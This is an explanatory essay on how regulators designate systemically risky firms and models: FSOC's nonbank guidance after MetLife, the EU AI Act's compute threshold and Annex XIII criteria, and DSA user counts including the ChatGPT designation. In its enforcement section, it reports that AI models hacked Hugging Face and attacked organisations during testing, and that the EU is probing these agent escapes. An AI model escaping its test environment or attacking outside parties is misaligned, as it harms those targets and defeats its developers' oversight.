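That is a fair criticism of how FSOC handled the case, but it doesn't show that a test needs a likelihood assessment. A stress scenario specifies how bad conditions become, but not how probable they are. If FSOC had fixed the scenario in advance and set a minimum level of damage, its power would have been limited without any estimate of MetLife's chance of failing. Basel limits its test with a published cut-off score. FSOC's 2012 guidance included numerical thresholds, but only to select firms for a closer look.

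### Three rewrites of the test

FSOC replaced the 2012 guidance in December 2019. Hulse (2024), testifying to Congress for the Chamber of Commerce, described the new version as a response to the MetLife ruling and to complaints about fairness. FSOC reversed the main changes in its *Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Determinations* (2023). FSOC's members unanimously approved the latest proposal, described in the U.S. Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Issues Proposed Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Designations*. The ABA Banking Journal's *FSOC proposes new guidelines for determining nonbank risks to financial stability* (2026) dates the proposal to 25 March.

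| | 2012 guidance | 2019 guidance | 2023 guidance | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of distress | Vulnerability factors, which FSOC did not treat as requiring an estimate | Required | Not required | Required, within the cost-benefit analysis |
| Cost-benefit analysis | Not required | Required | Not required | Required, and benefits must justify costs |
| Priority between tools | None stated | Regulate risky activities first | None | Regulate risky activities first |
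| Firms designated | 4 | 0 | 0 by July 2024 | Not in force |

The activities-based approach in the third row means dealing with a risky practice across a whole industry, usually through its existing regulators, before singling out a firm. MetLife had asked FSOC to try this for insurers.

In 2019 FSOC also raised the threshold for impact from "significant" to "severe" damage to the broader economy. In 2023 it called that definition too restrictive and adopted one with a lower threshold, in a separate document on how it analyses risk. The newer definition covers events that could substantially impair the financial system's ability to support economic activity. Treasury did not mention the definition when it announced the 2026 proposal.

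FSOC said in 2023 that it was dropping the likelihood assessment because Congress had not asked for one and because making one could cause the failure it was meant to assess. If creditors learned that regulators thought a firm likely to fail, they might rush to withdraw their money. The danger is real because FSOC must explain its designations publicly, and although it removes confidential information, it can't hide the result. Creditors can infer something about a firm's health from its designation if the test includes likelihood of failure, but not if the test considers only impact.

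Regulators can leave likelihood out of the designation and still consider it later. The 2023 guidance notes that the Federal Reserve must consider designated firms' "riskiness", along with their size and complexity, when it sets their duties. On this reading, Dodd-Frank has two stages, in which FSOC judges impact and the Federal Reserve then adjusts the duties.

### Likelihood inside a cost-benefit test

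The 2026 proposal would return likelihood to the first stage, as part of a comparison of the benefits and costs of designating a firm. Treasury's announcement gives no formula, but if designation works by making distress less likely, its yearly benefit is the fall in the probability of distress multiplied by the damage that distress would do.

Suppose an insurer's distress would cost the economy $200 billion. Its chance of distress is 1 in 500 a year, and supervision by the Federal Reserve would halve that to 1 in 1,000. The benefit of supervision is 0.001 × $200 billion, or $200 million a year. If the extra duties cost $150 million a year, FSOC would designate the firm. If the chance of distress were instead 1 in 2,000 before supervision halved it, the benefit would fall to $50 million a year and FSOC would not designate the firm, even though its distress would still cost the economy $200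 billion.

The decision then depends on distinguishing a 1 in 500 chance from a 1 in 2,000 chance, for a firm that may never have come close to failing. FSOC objected in 2023 that crises are too unpredictable for such an analysis to be reasonably estimable or useful. The example supports that objection for firms near the borderline. For a firm whose distress would do $2 trillion of damage, even the lower probability would give a benefit of $500 million a year, so confusing the two probabilities would not change the decision.

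The cost of designation is also uncertain. Wydra and colleagues argued that FSOC can't know the cost when it votes, because the Federal Reserve writes the duties later. The Federal Reserve proposed its standards for designated insurers in June 2016, about 18 months after the vote on MetLife. MetLife worried that the cost might weaken it. In the first version of the example, designation would add $100 million a year in expected harm, on top of the direct expense, if it raised the chance of distress from 0.2% to 0.25%.

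Some effects of designation are hard to classify as costs or benefits. In January 2016 MetLife announced that it would separate most of its US retail insurance business, partly because of the designation. Its lawyers presented this as a harm, but a smaller MetLife would probably do less damage if it failed, which is one aim of designation.

### Time to fix the problem first

The 2026 proposal also includes an "off-ramp" before designation. After a preliminary evaluation, FSOC would identify steps the firm or its regulators could take to deal with the threat, and would give them time to act. Unlike a developer rebutting a presumption under the EU AI Act, a firm that uses the off-ramp can accept that it posed a threat and then remove it.

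Firms already had a weaker version of this under the 2023 guidance. FSOC told a firm which risks it had found, and agreed that designation would not be warranted if the firm removed them before the final vote. But it did not expect to advise the firm on what to do, delay the process while the firm acted, or count steps the firm had promised but not completed. It worried about losing time while a threat grew.

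How well an off-ramp works depends on what the firm changes. An insurer that permanently sells a business with large exposures reduces the impact its failure would have. An insurer that avoids designation by holding more capital lowers its likelihood of failure, but it could pay the capital out once the review is over. FSOC would have to keep watching the firm, or get the firm's usual regulator to make the change binding.

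FSOC had not finalised the proposal by 15 July 2026. The U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) reports that FSOC members heard a summary of the public comments that day and agreed to keep working on the final version. *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring* (2026), which covers their next meeting, lists votes on the budget and the minutes but none on the guidance. The 2023 guidance stays in force until FSOC adopts a replacement.

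### Four designations, then none

FSOC had designated four firms by August 2016, all under the 2012 guidance: AIG and General Electric's finance arm in July 2013, the insurer Prudential that September, and MetLife in December 2014. The designations stopped under later versions of the guidance. *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), by CIGFO, a council of the inspectors general who oversee most of FSOC's member agencies, covers December 2019 to July 2024, when FSOC selected no companies for designation.

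The number of designations doesn't show whether the likelihood requirement of 2019 held FSOC back, because the early designations came soon after a crisis and the later years followed a court defeat. FSOC described the requirement in 2023 as an unwarranted hurdle, but it designated nobody in the first six months after removing it, a period too short to prove much. The number of designations also doesn't show whether FSOC missed a dangerous firm.

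The inspectors set out to judge whether the 2023 guidance was sufficient to deal with threats to financial stability, but reached no conclusion because they expected the 2026 proposal to change the process materially. The member agencies that answered their questionnaire thought the process supported FSOC's work. The inspectors found that the committee responsible for designations had not met during the period, although its charter required quarterly meetings. FSOC explained that there had been no company to discuss and that two other committees were monitoring risks. The inspectors accepted this and suggested changing the charter so that the committee need meet only when a company is under in-depth review.

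## The EU AI Act's class of models with systemic risk

Like the American law in the MetLife dispute, the EU's AI Act leaves it unclear whether a regulator must assess likelihood before designation. Its conditions for treating a general-purpose AI model as systemically risky concern what the model can do and how widely people use it. But the Act's separate definition of "systemic risk" refers to foreseeable harm, and a group of academics disagrees with the European Commission about what that definition adds to the test.

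### Three routes into the class

Under Article 51, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, a model enters the class if it meets either of two conditions. One is having "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. A model with such capabilities enters the class automatically, and its developer, whom the Act calls the provider, immediately takes on the heavier duties.

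This standard is relative, like a bank's score under the Basel method. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that the level of capability it refers to should change as models improve. A model could therefore fall below the standard while still being able to do just as much harm, which *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* calls a "moving target problem".

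It is unclear how such a model would leave the class. Under Article 52, its provider can dispute the classification when notifying the Commission, but the later reassessment procedure covers only models that the Commission has designated by decision.

Under Article 51(2), the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, unless the provider shows otherwise. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), reaching that level cost tens of millions of euros at the time.

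A common approximation is that training takes six operations per parameter (a number the model learns) per token (a short piece of text). A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, enough to trigger the presumption. The total also includes operations outside the main training run, such as those used to generate synthetic data and fine-tune the model. If a developer uses 8 × 10^24 operations on the main run, 1 × 10^24 on synthetic data and 2 × 10^24 on fine-tuning, the total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

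The Commission can also put a model in the class by decision, on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. It must find, using the seven criteria in Annex XIII, that the model has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to those of a model with high-impact capabilities.

| Annex XIII criterion | Capability, reach or neither |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Capability, indirectly |
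| Quality or size of the training data | Capability, indirectly |
| Training compute, or stand-ins such as cost, time and energy | Capability, indirectly |
| Types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences | Neither on its own |
| Benchmarks and evaluations, including adaptability, autonomy and access to tools | Capability |
| Impact on the EU market through reach, presumed at 10,000 registered business users | Reach |
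| Number of registered end users | Reach |

A model's type of input and output helps the Commission decide which models to compare it with and what kind of harm to consider, but does not show how capable it is. For example, a model that handles biological sequences raises different concerns from one that writes text, though it may be no more capable.

None of the criteria measures how probable harm is, how good the safeguards are or how many people want to misuse the model. Access to tools comes closest to measuring likelihood, because a model that can run code or move money needs less human help to cause harm. The Annex also doesn't weight the criteria. Under Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the Commission should make an "overall assessment", which gives it far more discretion than bank supervisors have under the Basel Committee's fixed percentages.

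### Whether the definition contains a likelihood test

Article 3(65) sets three conditions for a systemic risk. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market because of either the models' reach or "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the businesses that build on the models.

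A harm can be "reasonably foreseeable" without being probable, so the phrase is not a test of likelihood. A developer can foresee that criminals might use a model to attack a hospital, whether the yearly chance is 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000. The phrase excludes only harms that no careful person would have anticipated. It also does not apply to every case, because an impact that comes from a model's reach satisfies the same part of the definition.

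The definition of "risk" in Article 3(2) is a stronger argument for considering likelihood, because it combines the probability of harm with its severity. If "risk" has the same meaning inside "systemic risk", a very severe but almost impossible harm might not qualify. But a regulator who wanted to assess probability and severity together would have to set a minimum probability, a period over which to measure it and a rule for combining it with severity, because the Act provides none of these.

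The recitals, which help courts interpret a law but can't override its articles, give some support both to counting likelihood in classification and to leaving it out. Recital 110 lists influences on systemic risk that include misuse, reliability and the way a provider releases a model, all of which affect likelihood at least as much as impact. However, that recital describes what makes the risk larger or smaller, while Recital 111 deals with classification. Its grounds for considering that a model presents systemic risks are high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach", and they don't include misuse or reliability.

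Recital 111 leaves a little room to consider likelihood. Future thresholds and benchmarks could take account of how providers release their models, which matters because openly published weights make misuse easier. The Commission's 2024 document adds that the class may change with "potential societal adaptation" to advanced AI. For example, if hospitals became much better at repelling cyberattacks, the same hacking skill would do less harm, which might justify a higher threshold. In both cases, the Commission would consider likelihood when setting a rule for all models, without estimating it for any particular model.

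### Whether high-impact capabilities are enough

In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Philipp Hacker, Lilian Edwards and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argue that to enter the class, a model must both have high-impact capabilities and present systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it. Otherwise, they point out, any of the most advanced models would enter the class, even if near-perfect guardrails prevented it from doing large-scale harm.

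The definition's scope then depends on what "specific to" high-impact capabilities means. If only the most advanced models could present such a risk, very little would qualify, because older models can also help with cyberattacks and disinformation. If the risk only had to come from abilities that advanced models share with others, such as writing text, the definition could cover widespread discrimination and false information. The three academics would prefer that broader result but don't think the text supports it. They conclude that a risk is specific to advanced models if its combined probability and severity are significantly higher than in less advanced ones.

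This interpretation would add a likelihood assessment to the test, because someone would have to estimate the chance of harm both with and without the new model. Suppose that, with only older models available, the yearly chance of a 10 billion euro cyberattack is 1 in 1,000. A new model that raised it to 1 in 100 would present a systemic risk, even though the attack would be no more damaging. If older models had already raised the chance to 1 in 100 and the new one added nothing, the risk would be just as high but would not count as systemic.

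The Commission's guidelines, by contrast, hold that a model belongs to the class from the moment it meets either condition in Article 51, with no further proof of systemic risk. The wording of Article 51 supports this view, since a model "shall be classified" if it meets "any of the following conditions". Recital 111 also supports it by treating high-impact capabilities as sufficient grounds.

Article 52(2) is harder to fit with the idea that high-impact capabilities always amount to systemic risk. It allows a provider to show that a model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks "although it meets that requirement", meaning the requirement of having high-impact capabilities. The lawmakers must therefore have thought that a model could have the capabilities without the risk. The Commission also accepts this, and its guidelines discuss providers who make that argument.

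The provisions are consistent if providers can use the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) as a defence. High-impact capabilities are enough to put a model in the class, and its provider can then try to prove that it presents no systemic risk. Under Article 52(3), the model stays in the class if the provider "was not able to demonstrate" this. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh are therefore right that high-impact capabilities and systemic risk are different concepts, but the text does not require proof of systemic risk to put a model in the class.

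On their reading, a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, which a hugely popular model of ordinary ability lacks. That also makes it hard to designate such a model for its reach, even though Article 51(1)(b) lets the Commission designate models for their impact. The three academics blame the drafting. They want lawmakers to define systemic risk separately from the thresholds for heavier duties, and to admit that the thresholds are practical choices. A compute threshold can spare small companies those duties and give everyone a clear rule without implying that models below it are safe.

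### Notification, rebuttal and reassessment

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the requirement or learning that it will. Developers reserve computing power well in advance, so under the guidelines they should estimate a model's total compute before the main training run begins. If the estimate exceeds 10^25, the two-week period starts then. A provider that expects to stay below the threshold must keep monitoring its compute. If a provider fails to give a required notification, the Commission can still designate the model and may fine the provider.

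The provider can send arguments against the classification with its notification. The simplest argument is that the model is not among the most advanced, which the provider can support with benchmark results or, for an unfinished model, with forecasts. The evidence must be enough to call the presumption "manifestly" into question. The Commission will consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, so the provider of a model at 1.1 × 10^25 should have an easier case than the provider of one at 2 × 10^26.

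Disputing the classification does not suspend the provider's duties, so the provider gains little by prolonging the dispute. If the Commission accepts the provider's arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. The Commission can reverse that decision if the facts change substantially or the evidence turns out to be misleading. It can also still designate the model later under Annex XIII.

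After the Commission designates a model under Annex XIII, the provider must wait at least six months before requesting a reassessment. The request must be based on reasons that have arisen since the decision, such as a steep fall in the number of users.

### Why safeguards do not keep a model out

Under paragraph 40 of the European Commission's guidelines, existing or planned safeguards "are not suitable grounds" for excluding a model from the class if its provider admits that it has high-impact capabilities. The Commission reasons that such a model still poses systemic risks, which its provider must keep assessing and reducing. The provider can count the same safeguards towards that duty.

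If a model were removed from the class because of its guardrails, its provider would no longer have this duty and could weaken the guardrails, just as a bank removed from the Basel list could reduce its capital.

The legal text is less clear. Article 52(2) refers to a model's "specific characteristics", and a provider could argue that refusals trained into the weights are a characteristic of the model, unlike monitoring or restricted access. The guidelines don't make this distinction. They also give no example of an argument that would succeed for a model with high-impact capabilities, so the defence may be very narrow in practice. Since the guidelines don't bind providers, the EU's Court of Justice would make the final decision.

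### Likelihood in the second stage

Once a model is in the class, Article 55 requires its provider to assess and mitigate systemic risks, including those that come from developing the model. Because the Act defines risk by both probability and severity, the provider must consider how likely harm is as well as what the model could do. According to *Recital 114*, part of the Act's preamble reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, the necessary evaluations include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

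Under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary compliance guide published in July 2025, signatories estimate the probability and severity of harm, in numbers or in words such as "unlikely", and then decide whether the risk is acceptable. The Code specifies four risks for them to consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. If a risk is unacceptable, signatories must reduce it, for example by adding safeguards or delaying release.

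One of the Code's duties also depends on how much a model adds to what is already available. Signatories need not apply the Code's security measures to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, because stealing the less capable model would gain an attacker very little.

The Act therefore uses capabilities to decide whether a model enters the class, while risk affects what its provider must do afterwards. The European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025) describes the law as regulating general-purpose models according to their capabilities and AI systems according to their risks. For general-purpose models, that description is accurate only for entry into the class. If model A from the earlier example had high-impact capabilities, it would enter the class with or without its safeguards. The safeguards would then help its provider comply with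 Article 55.

Under the AI Act, the provider makes the first estimate of likelihood, whereas in the Irish system a supervisor does. The provider has a reason to underestimate, because a low estimate saves it money on safeguards. The two-stage design limits the damage from a biased estimate, because the model stays in the class regardless. The Commission can also demand documents or evaluate the model itself, although it has to notice the bias first.

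### How many models the class contains

Published counts of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP differ widely. Tech Jack Solutions reported 12 "notable" models in April 2026, citing the research institute Epoch AI. A month later, its *Epoch AI May 7 Data* put the number above 30, also citing Epoch. New releases are unlikely to explain this jump, so the two counts probably cover different sets of models.

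The growing number of models above the threshold creates a legal problem, because the threshold is fixed while high-impact capabilities are defined relative to the most advanced models. Passing 10^25 operations was good evidence that a model was among the most advanced when very few had done so, but it is weaker evidence once dozens have. More providers then have a plausible case for rebutting the presumption that their models have high-impact capabilities.

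Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass the compute threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarises an internal note that lists a review of the threshold as a priority for the year and the criteria for systemic risk as a lower priority. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still has the original figure.

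The main amendments of 2026 also did not change the test. The European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, but the Commission's marked-up text shows no changes to Articles 51 and 52.

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of the models in the class and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. No list or decision designating a particular model was publicly known by early December 2026. Providers' duties don't depend on the list, but without one, outsiders can't check whether the Commission has missed a model or accepted a weak rebuttal.

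### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their market access and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or 15 million euros, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first formal requests for information to 29 August. Some concerned the security, external evaluation and monitoring of models. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. Other requests, sent to more than 30 companies, concerned training data and copyright. The duties in those areas apply to general-purpose models whether or not they are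 classed as having systemic risk.

The most prominent case involves harm that has already happened. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had attacked three organisations during testing. The Commission asked both companies for information in October, and they replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, published on 4 December, reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the replies.

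The legal question in that case is whether the Act covers a model during testing, not whether the model is capable enough for the class. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act excludes models used for research before they reach the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who accepts that the rules do not apply during testing, but says they do apply if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

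Under that position, rules that were supposed to apply before any harm occurred would apply only after an incident. If a model were not yet on the market, its provider would have no duty to prevent an escape until one had happened. The Commission's guidelines suggest otherwise, because they define a model's lifecycle as starting at the main training run and say that providers should assess systemic risk continuously from then on.

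## User numbers as a ground for designation

The AI Act allows the European Commission to designate a general-purpose AI model as posing systemic risk because of its reach. Apart from the presumption at 10,000 registered business users, the Act sets no method for counting users and no threshold for users who are members of the public. The Commission has more experience with user numbers under the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law covering online platforms and search engines. Since 2023, it has designated services under the DSA based on their number of users, without having to find that any of them is likely to cause harm.

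### The 45 million threshold

Under Article 33 of the DSA, the Commission designates a platform or search engine once it averages at least 45 million monthly users in the EU (about 10% of the population) over six months. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that search engines must publish their own user counts at least every six months.

A designated service must assess and reduce the "systemic risks" it creates, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections. It must also pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data. If its user count stays below 45 million for a whole year, the Commission can revoke the designation, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*.

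Lawmakers justified the threshold by impact. In its judgment on Amazon, the EU General Court (2025) quotes a recital under which very large platforms may cause societal risks "different in scope and impact" from those of smaller ones. While preparing the law, the Commission considered "qualitative" criteria that would take each platform's social and economic effects into account. It rejected them because deciding case by case could create legal uncertainty and make designation slower and more expensive.

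### What the courts have decided

Amazon's own figures showed that its store had more than 45 million users, so it challenged the rule instead of the count. It argued that marketplaces can't cause systemic risks because, unlike banks, they aren't interconnected, so trouble at one doesn't spread to others. In November 2025 the court replied that the DSA covers risks to society as a whole. A company with no ties to its competitors can also cause such risks if it reaches enough people.

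Amazon also argued that illegal products are more likely to appear on small marketplaces, because large ones are more careful of their reputation. The court did not decide whether this was true. It was enough that illegal products could appear on a large marketplace, where more people could buy them.

The ruling establishes that a test based on user numbers is lawful, but not that it is the best test available, because EU judges overturn a legislative choice of this kind only if it is "manifestly inappropriate". The Commission was also in a safer position than FSOC was against MetLife. FSOC lost partly because it had departed from its own guidance, whereas the DSA itself sets the 45 million figure and requires the Commission to apply it.

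Legal scholars disagree about what the judgment means for comparisons with banking. In *What makes a risk “systemic”?*, Palumbo argues that it breaks with financial regulation, since connections between companies now matter only if they increase the scale of harm. In *Amazon, systemic risk, and the Digital Services Act*, Stanescu (2026) replies that the court rejected only one use of the comparison. Both regimes still identify large firms before any harm occurs and supervise them more closely. Stanescu's point seems stronger for designation, because the Basel Committee also designates banks without considering how likely they are to fail.

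The online fashion shop Zalando objected that its curated selection of goods poses no systemic risk (MLex, *Zalando to challenge EU court ruling upholding VLOP status under DSA*, 2025). According to Palumbo, the court held that the Commission did not need to assess whether a particular service actually causes such risks.

### Disputes over the count

Because the test leaves out likelihood, the user count is decisive, and companies have disputed the count too. Zalando sells its own goods alongside those of other sellers, and only the other sellers' goods make it a "platform" under the DSA. It claimed about 30 million users, based on those sellers' share of its sales. The Commission counted all of its visitors, more than 83 million. According to the EU General Court's *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal against the designation* (2025), anyone who had merely seen another seller's listing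 counted as a user, and the court accepted the higher number because Zalando couldn't separate these people from its other visitors.

The pornography site Stripchat had three different user counts for the same period. Its owner first declared 31.8 million users, but the Commission put the number above 62 million and designated the site in December 2023, according to ABC Color's *Justicia UE avala que Bruselas designara a Stripchat como plataforma* (2026). Most of the gap came from one deduction. Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that the owner had subtracted 49% for people who left after viewing one page. The Commission objected that the 62 million figure already excluded enough of those visits.

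In 2024 the analytics firm behind the data revised its method, which lowered the user count to 37.3 million, below the threshold. The court still upheld the designation in October 2026, because its legality depended on the information available when the Commission made it. If the revised figure is right, Stripchat was a false positive even by the DSA's own test. The court also accepted that the Commission had never prescribed a counting method, so each company must choose one and defend it.

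The Commission had already dropped Stripchat's designation by the time of the ruling (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Zalando and Amazon have appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, and three other pornography sites are still waiting for a first ruling.

### How the Commission classified ChatGPT

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated OpenAI's ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine" (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to receive the designation. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties.

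The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* reports OpenAI's early counts for the search feature, which rose from 11.2 million monthly EU users in October 2024 to 41.3 million in the six months to March 2025. The average for the following six months was 120.4 million, well above the threshold for designation. The latest figure, in OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, is 185.6 million for the six months to September 2026, more than four times the threshold.

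Even so, the Commission took eleven months from the end of the first period above 45 million users to make its decision. Despite the numerical threshold, it still had to judge whether a chatbot counts as a search engine. A spokesman quoted by GDN Online said that officials would have to analyse large language models on a "case-by-case basis". Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* reports that the Commission eventually called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies because it can search the web.

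It is still unclear how much of ChatGPT the decision covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that search users are only part of ChatGPT's audience, and that many conversations never involve a web search. OpenAI must also assess risks from "related systems", and they think the chat function could qualify as one. However, Centrum.cz's *ChatGPT je podle EU vyhledávač* quotes Christel Schaldemose, a Danish member of the European Parliament who worked on the DSA, warning that some risks of the chatbot itself fall outside the strictest duties.

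The designation also doesn't place any OpenAI model in the AI Act's systemic-risk class, because the DSA applies to services and that class consists of models. A service can run several models and a model can power many services, so the number of ChatGPT users doesn't directly measure any one model's reach.

### Counting the people who use a model

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to count a model's users. The study was written for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, but its proposals are not Commission policy. It defines reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model by giving it an input to which it responds.

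A person counts as a user of a model if they interact with it directly, for example by typing a question into a chatbot or uploading a document for analysis. Indirect exposure, such as reading an article that a model wrote or having a spam filter sort one's email, does not count. If it did, almost every internet user would be a user of every major model, and user numbers would no longer distinguish between models.

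How to count users depends on how they access the model. Some use a website or app, while others use an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the model.

| Access | What the host counts each month | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Website or app with registration | Registered users who send more than N requests to the model | Few errors, since one account is usually one person |
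| Website or app without registration | Internet addresses that send more than N requests | One person may use several addresses |
| API | Customers who make more than N requests | One customer may run an app with many users of its own |

The researchers do not set a value for N. They want it to be higher than 1, to exclude people who try a model once, but low enough to include casual users. Stripchat's dispute over whether to count people who left after one page shows how much this choice can matter.

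For APIs, the researchers considered counting access keys or requests instead of customers. But one customer can create many keys and make millions of requests, so either count can overstate the number of users. Keys also aren't tied to a particular model. Counting customers can understate the number of users, because a company whose app serves a million people appears as one user. The researchers therefore propose requiring the company that runs the app to report its users as well.

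Anyone who makes a general-purpose model available, including companies that host models developed by others, would have to send the authority a monthly file with the number of EU users for each such model they offer. The authority would add up the figures for each model and compare the total with a threshold.

The researchers think a plausible cut-off for reporting user numbers would be in the thousands, which would exempt small hosts but still cover hundreds of companies. The threshold for treating a model's reach as relevant to systemic risk would be much higher, probably in the millions. Because there is little public data on how many people use each model, they suggest collecting reports for several months before setting either threshold.

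Röttger and colleagues do not address whether the AI Act allows the Commission to demand these reports. Their proposal depends on the Commission having this power, because they consider the alternatives inadequate. Downloads and online mentions can't show how many people in the EU used a model in a given month, or when the number fell below a threshold. Download counts also don't exist for models whose weights are private. Surveys fail because most people don't know which model, let alone which version, a chatbot is running. The authority would also have to survey a large sample very regularly, which would be expensive.

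### How far double counting can mislead

Adding up reported user numbers counts some people more than once. A person may use the same model through several hosts, or through both the app and the API of one host. A company whose app runs on an API is counted as an API customer in addition to its own users.

Suppose three companies host the same model and report 6 million, 3.5 million and 1.5 million users for one month. The reported total is 11 million. If 1.8 million people used exactly two of the hosts and 100,000 used all three, the total counts the first group once too often and the second group twice too often:

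11.0 − 1.8 − (2 × 0.1) = 9.0 million

The reported total is 2 million too high, an error of 22%. The authority would wrongly treat the model as having crossed a threshold of 10 million, but the error would make no difference if the threshold were 5 million. If other models had the same proportion of overlap, the authority would misclassify only those with between about 8.2 million and 10 million real users under the 10 million threshold.

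The reported total can also be too low. Suppose one of the hosts sells API access to a company whose app has 3 million users, and that company fails to report. If none of those people use the model elsewhere, the true number is 12 million, but the reported total is 11 million.

Röttger and colleagues judge the overall effect of double counting negligible, but give no figures for how often users overlap. The authority couldn't correct for double counting because the reports would contain only totals. The researchers are probably right that it wouldn't matter for the most popular models. ChatGPT's search count would exceed the DSA threshold even if it were cut by three-quarters. But Roblox, which the Commission designated on the same day, had estimated 46.6 million users, so a 4% overcount would have changed the result.

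### Frequent small harms and rare large ones

The researchers argue that wide use creates risks of its own, mainly through bias. A model that tends to argue against AI regulation, for instance, might sway only a few of the people who ask about it, but across millions of users this could shift public debate. A model could similarly spread American cultural norms, reinforce gender stereotypes or repeat errors about climate change, even if it were not among the most advanced models.

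According to Röttger and colleagues, harms from a model's reach are probably less severe than those from frontier capability, such as help with a biological weapon, because reach alone does not plausibly cause a catastrophe. But harms from reach are "almost certainly materialising right now" through ordinary use, whereas experts disagree about how probable the catastrophic harms are. The researchers support the claim about present harms with hypothetical examples and the fact that people already use these models widely. They do not measure any change in public opinion.

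If they are right, capability and reach stand for different mixes of severity and likelihood. Model A from the earlier example had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing 10 billion euros of harm. Suppose that model C, which has 50 million users, is certain to cause an average of 20 cents of harm to each of them every year. Putting a price on political bias is artificial, but it allows a comparison:

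- Model A: 0.001 × 10 billion euros = 10 million euros a year
- Model C: 1 × 50 million × 0.20 euros = 10 million euros a year

A joint test based on expected loss would treat A and C alike. An impact-only test that designated every model capable of more than 1 billion euros of harm would include A and leave out C. The case for designating C depends on its harm being nearly certain, so a regulator who uses reach as a criterion is partly judging likelihood, even without estimating a probability.

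That judgement also depends on whether the model has a harmful bias. If model C had none, its 50 million users would not suffer this harm. The number of users indicates how far a bias would spread, but establishing whether the bias exists requires testing of the kind proposed in a companion study on safety benchmarks.

### Objections to a reach criterion

Röttger and colleagues conclude that the Commission could use reach, not that it should. A criterion based solely on reach would cover widely used models with weaker capabilities, placing duties on more companies. It could also distract from the dangers some people consider most serious. The authority would need experts on social effects as well as security, and some governments might see rules about bias as political.

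The duties might also fit the risk poorly. The researchers examined a draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice and found that its main risks all came from frontier capabilities. Protecting a model's weights from theft, for example, doesn't reduce political bias. They thought more general duties, such as documenting risks and the measures taken against them, could still help. The DSA is a closer match because it requires designated services to consider elections and fundamental rights. However, it might not cover conversations in which ChatGPT doesn't search the web.

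The definition of reach leaves out some ways a model can affect many people. If a newspaper used a model to write articles for 5 million readers, only the journalists who gave it instructions would count. The researchers also set aside models used in critical settings such as hospitals, infrastructure and finance, where the danger depends more on what the model controls than on how many people use it. A model that helped run a national power grid might have only a few dozen users, but its failure could affect everyone connected to the grid.

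## A proposal to test for harmful tendencies as well as capability

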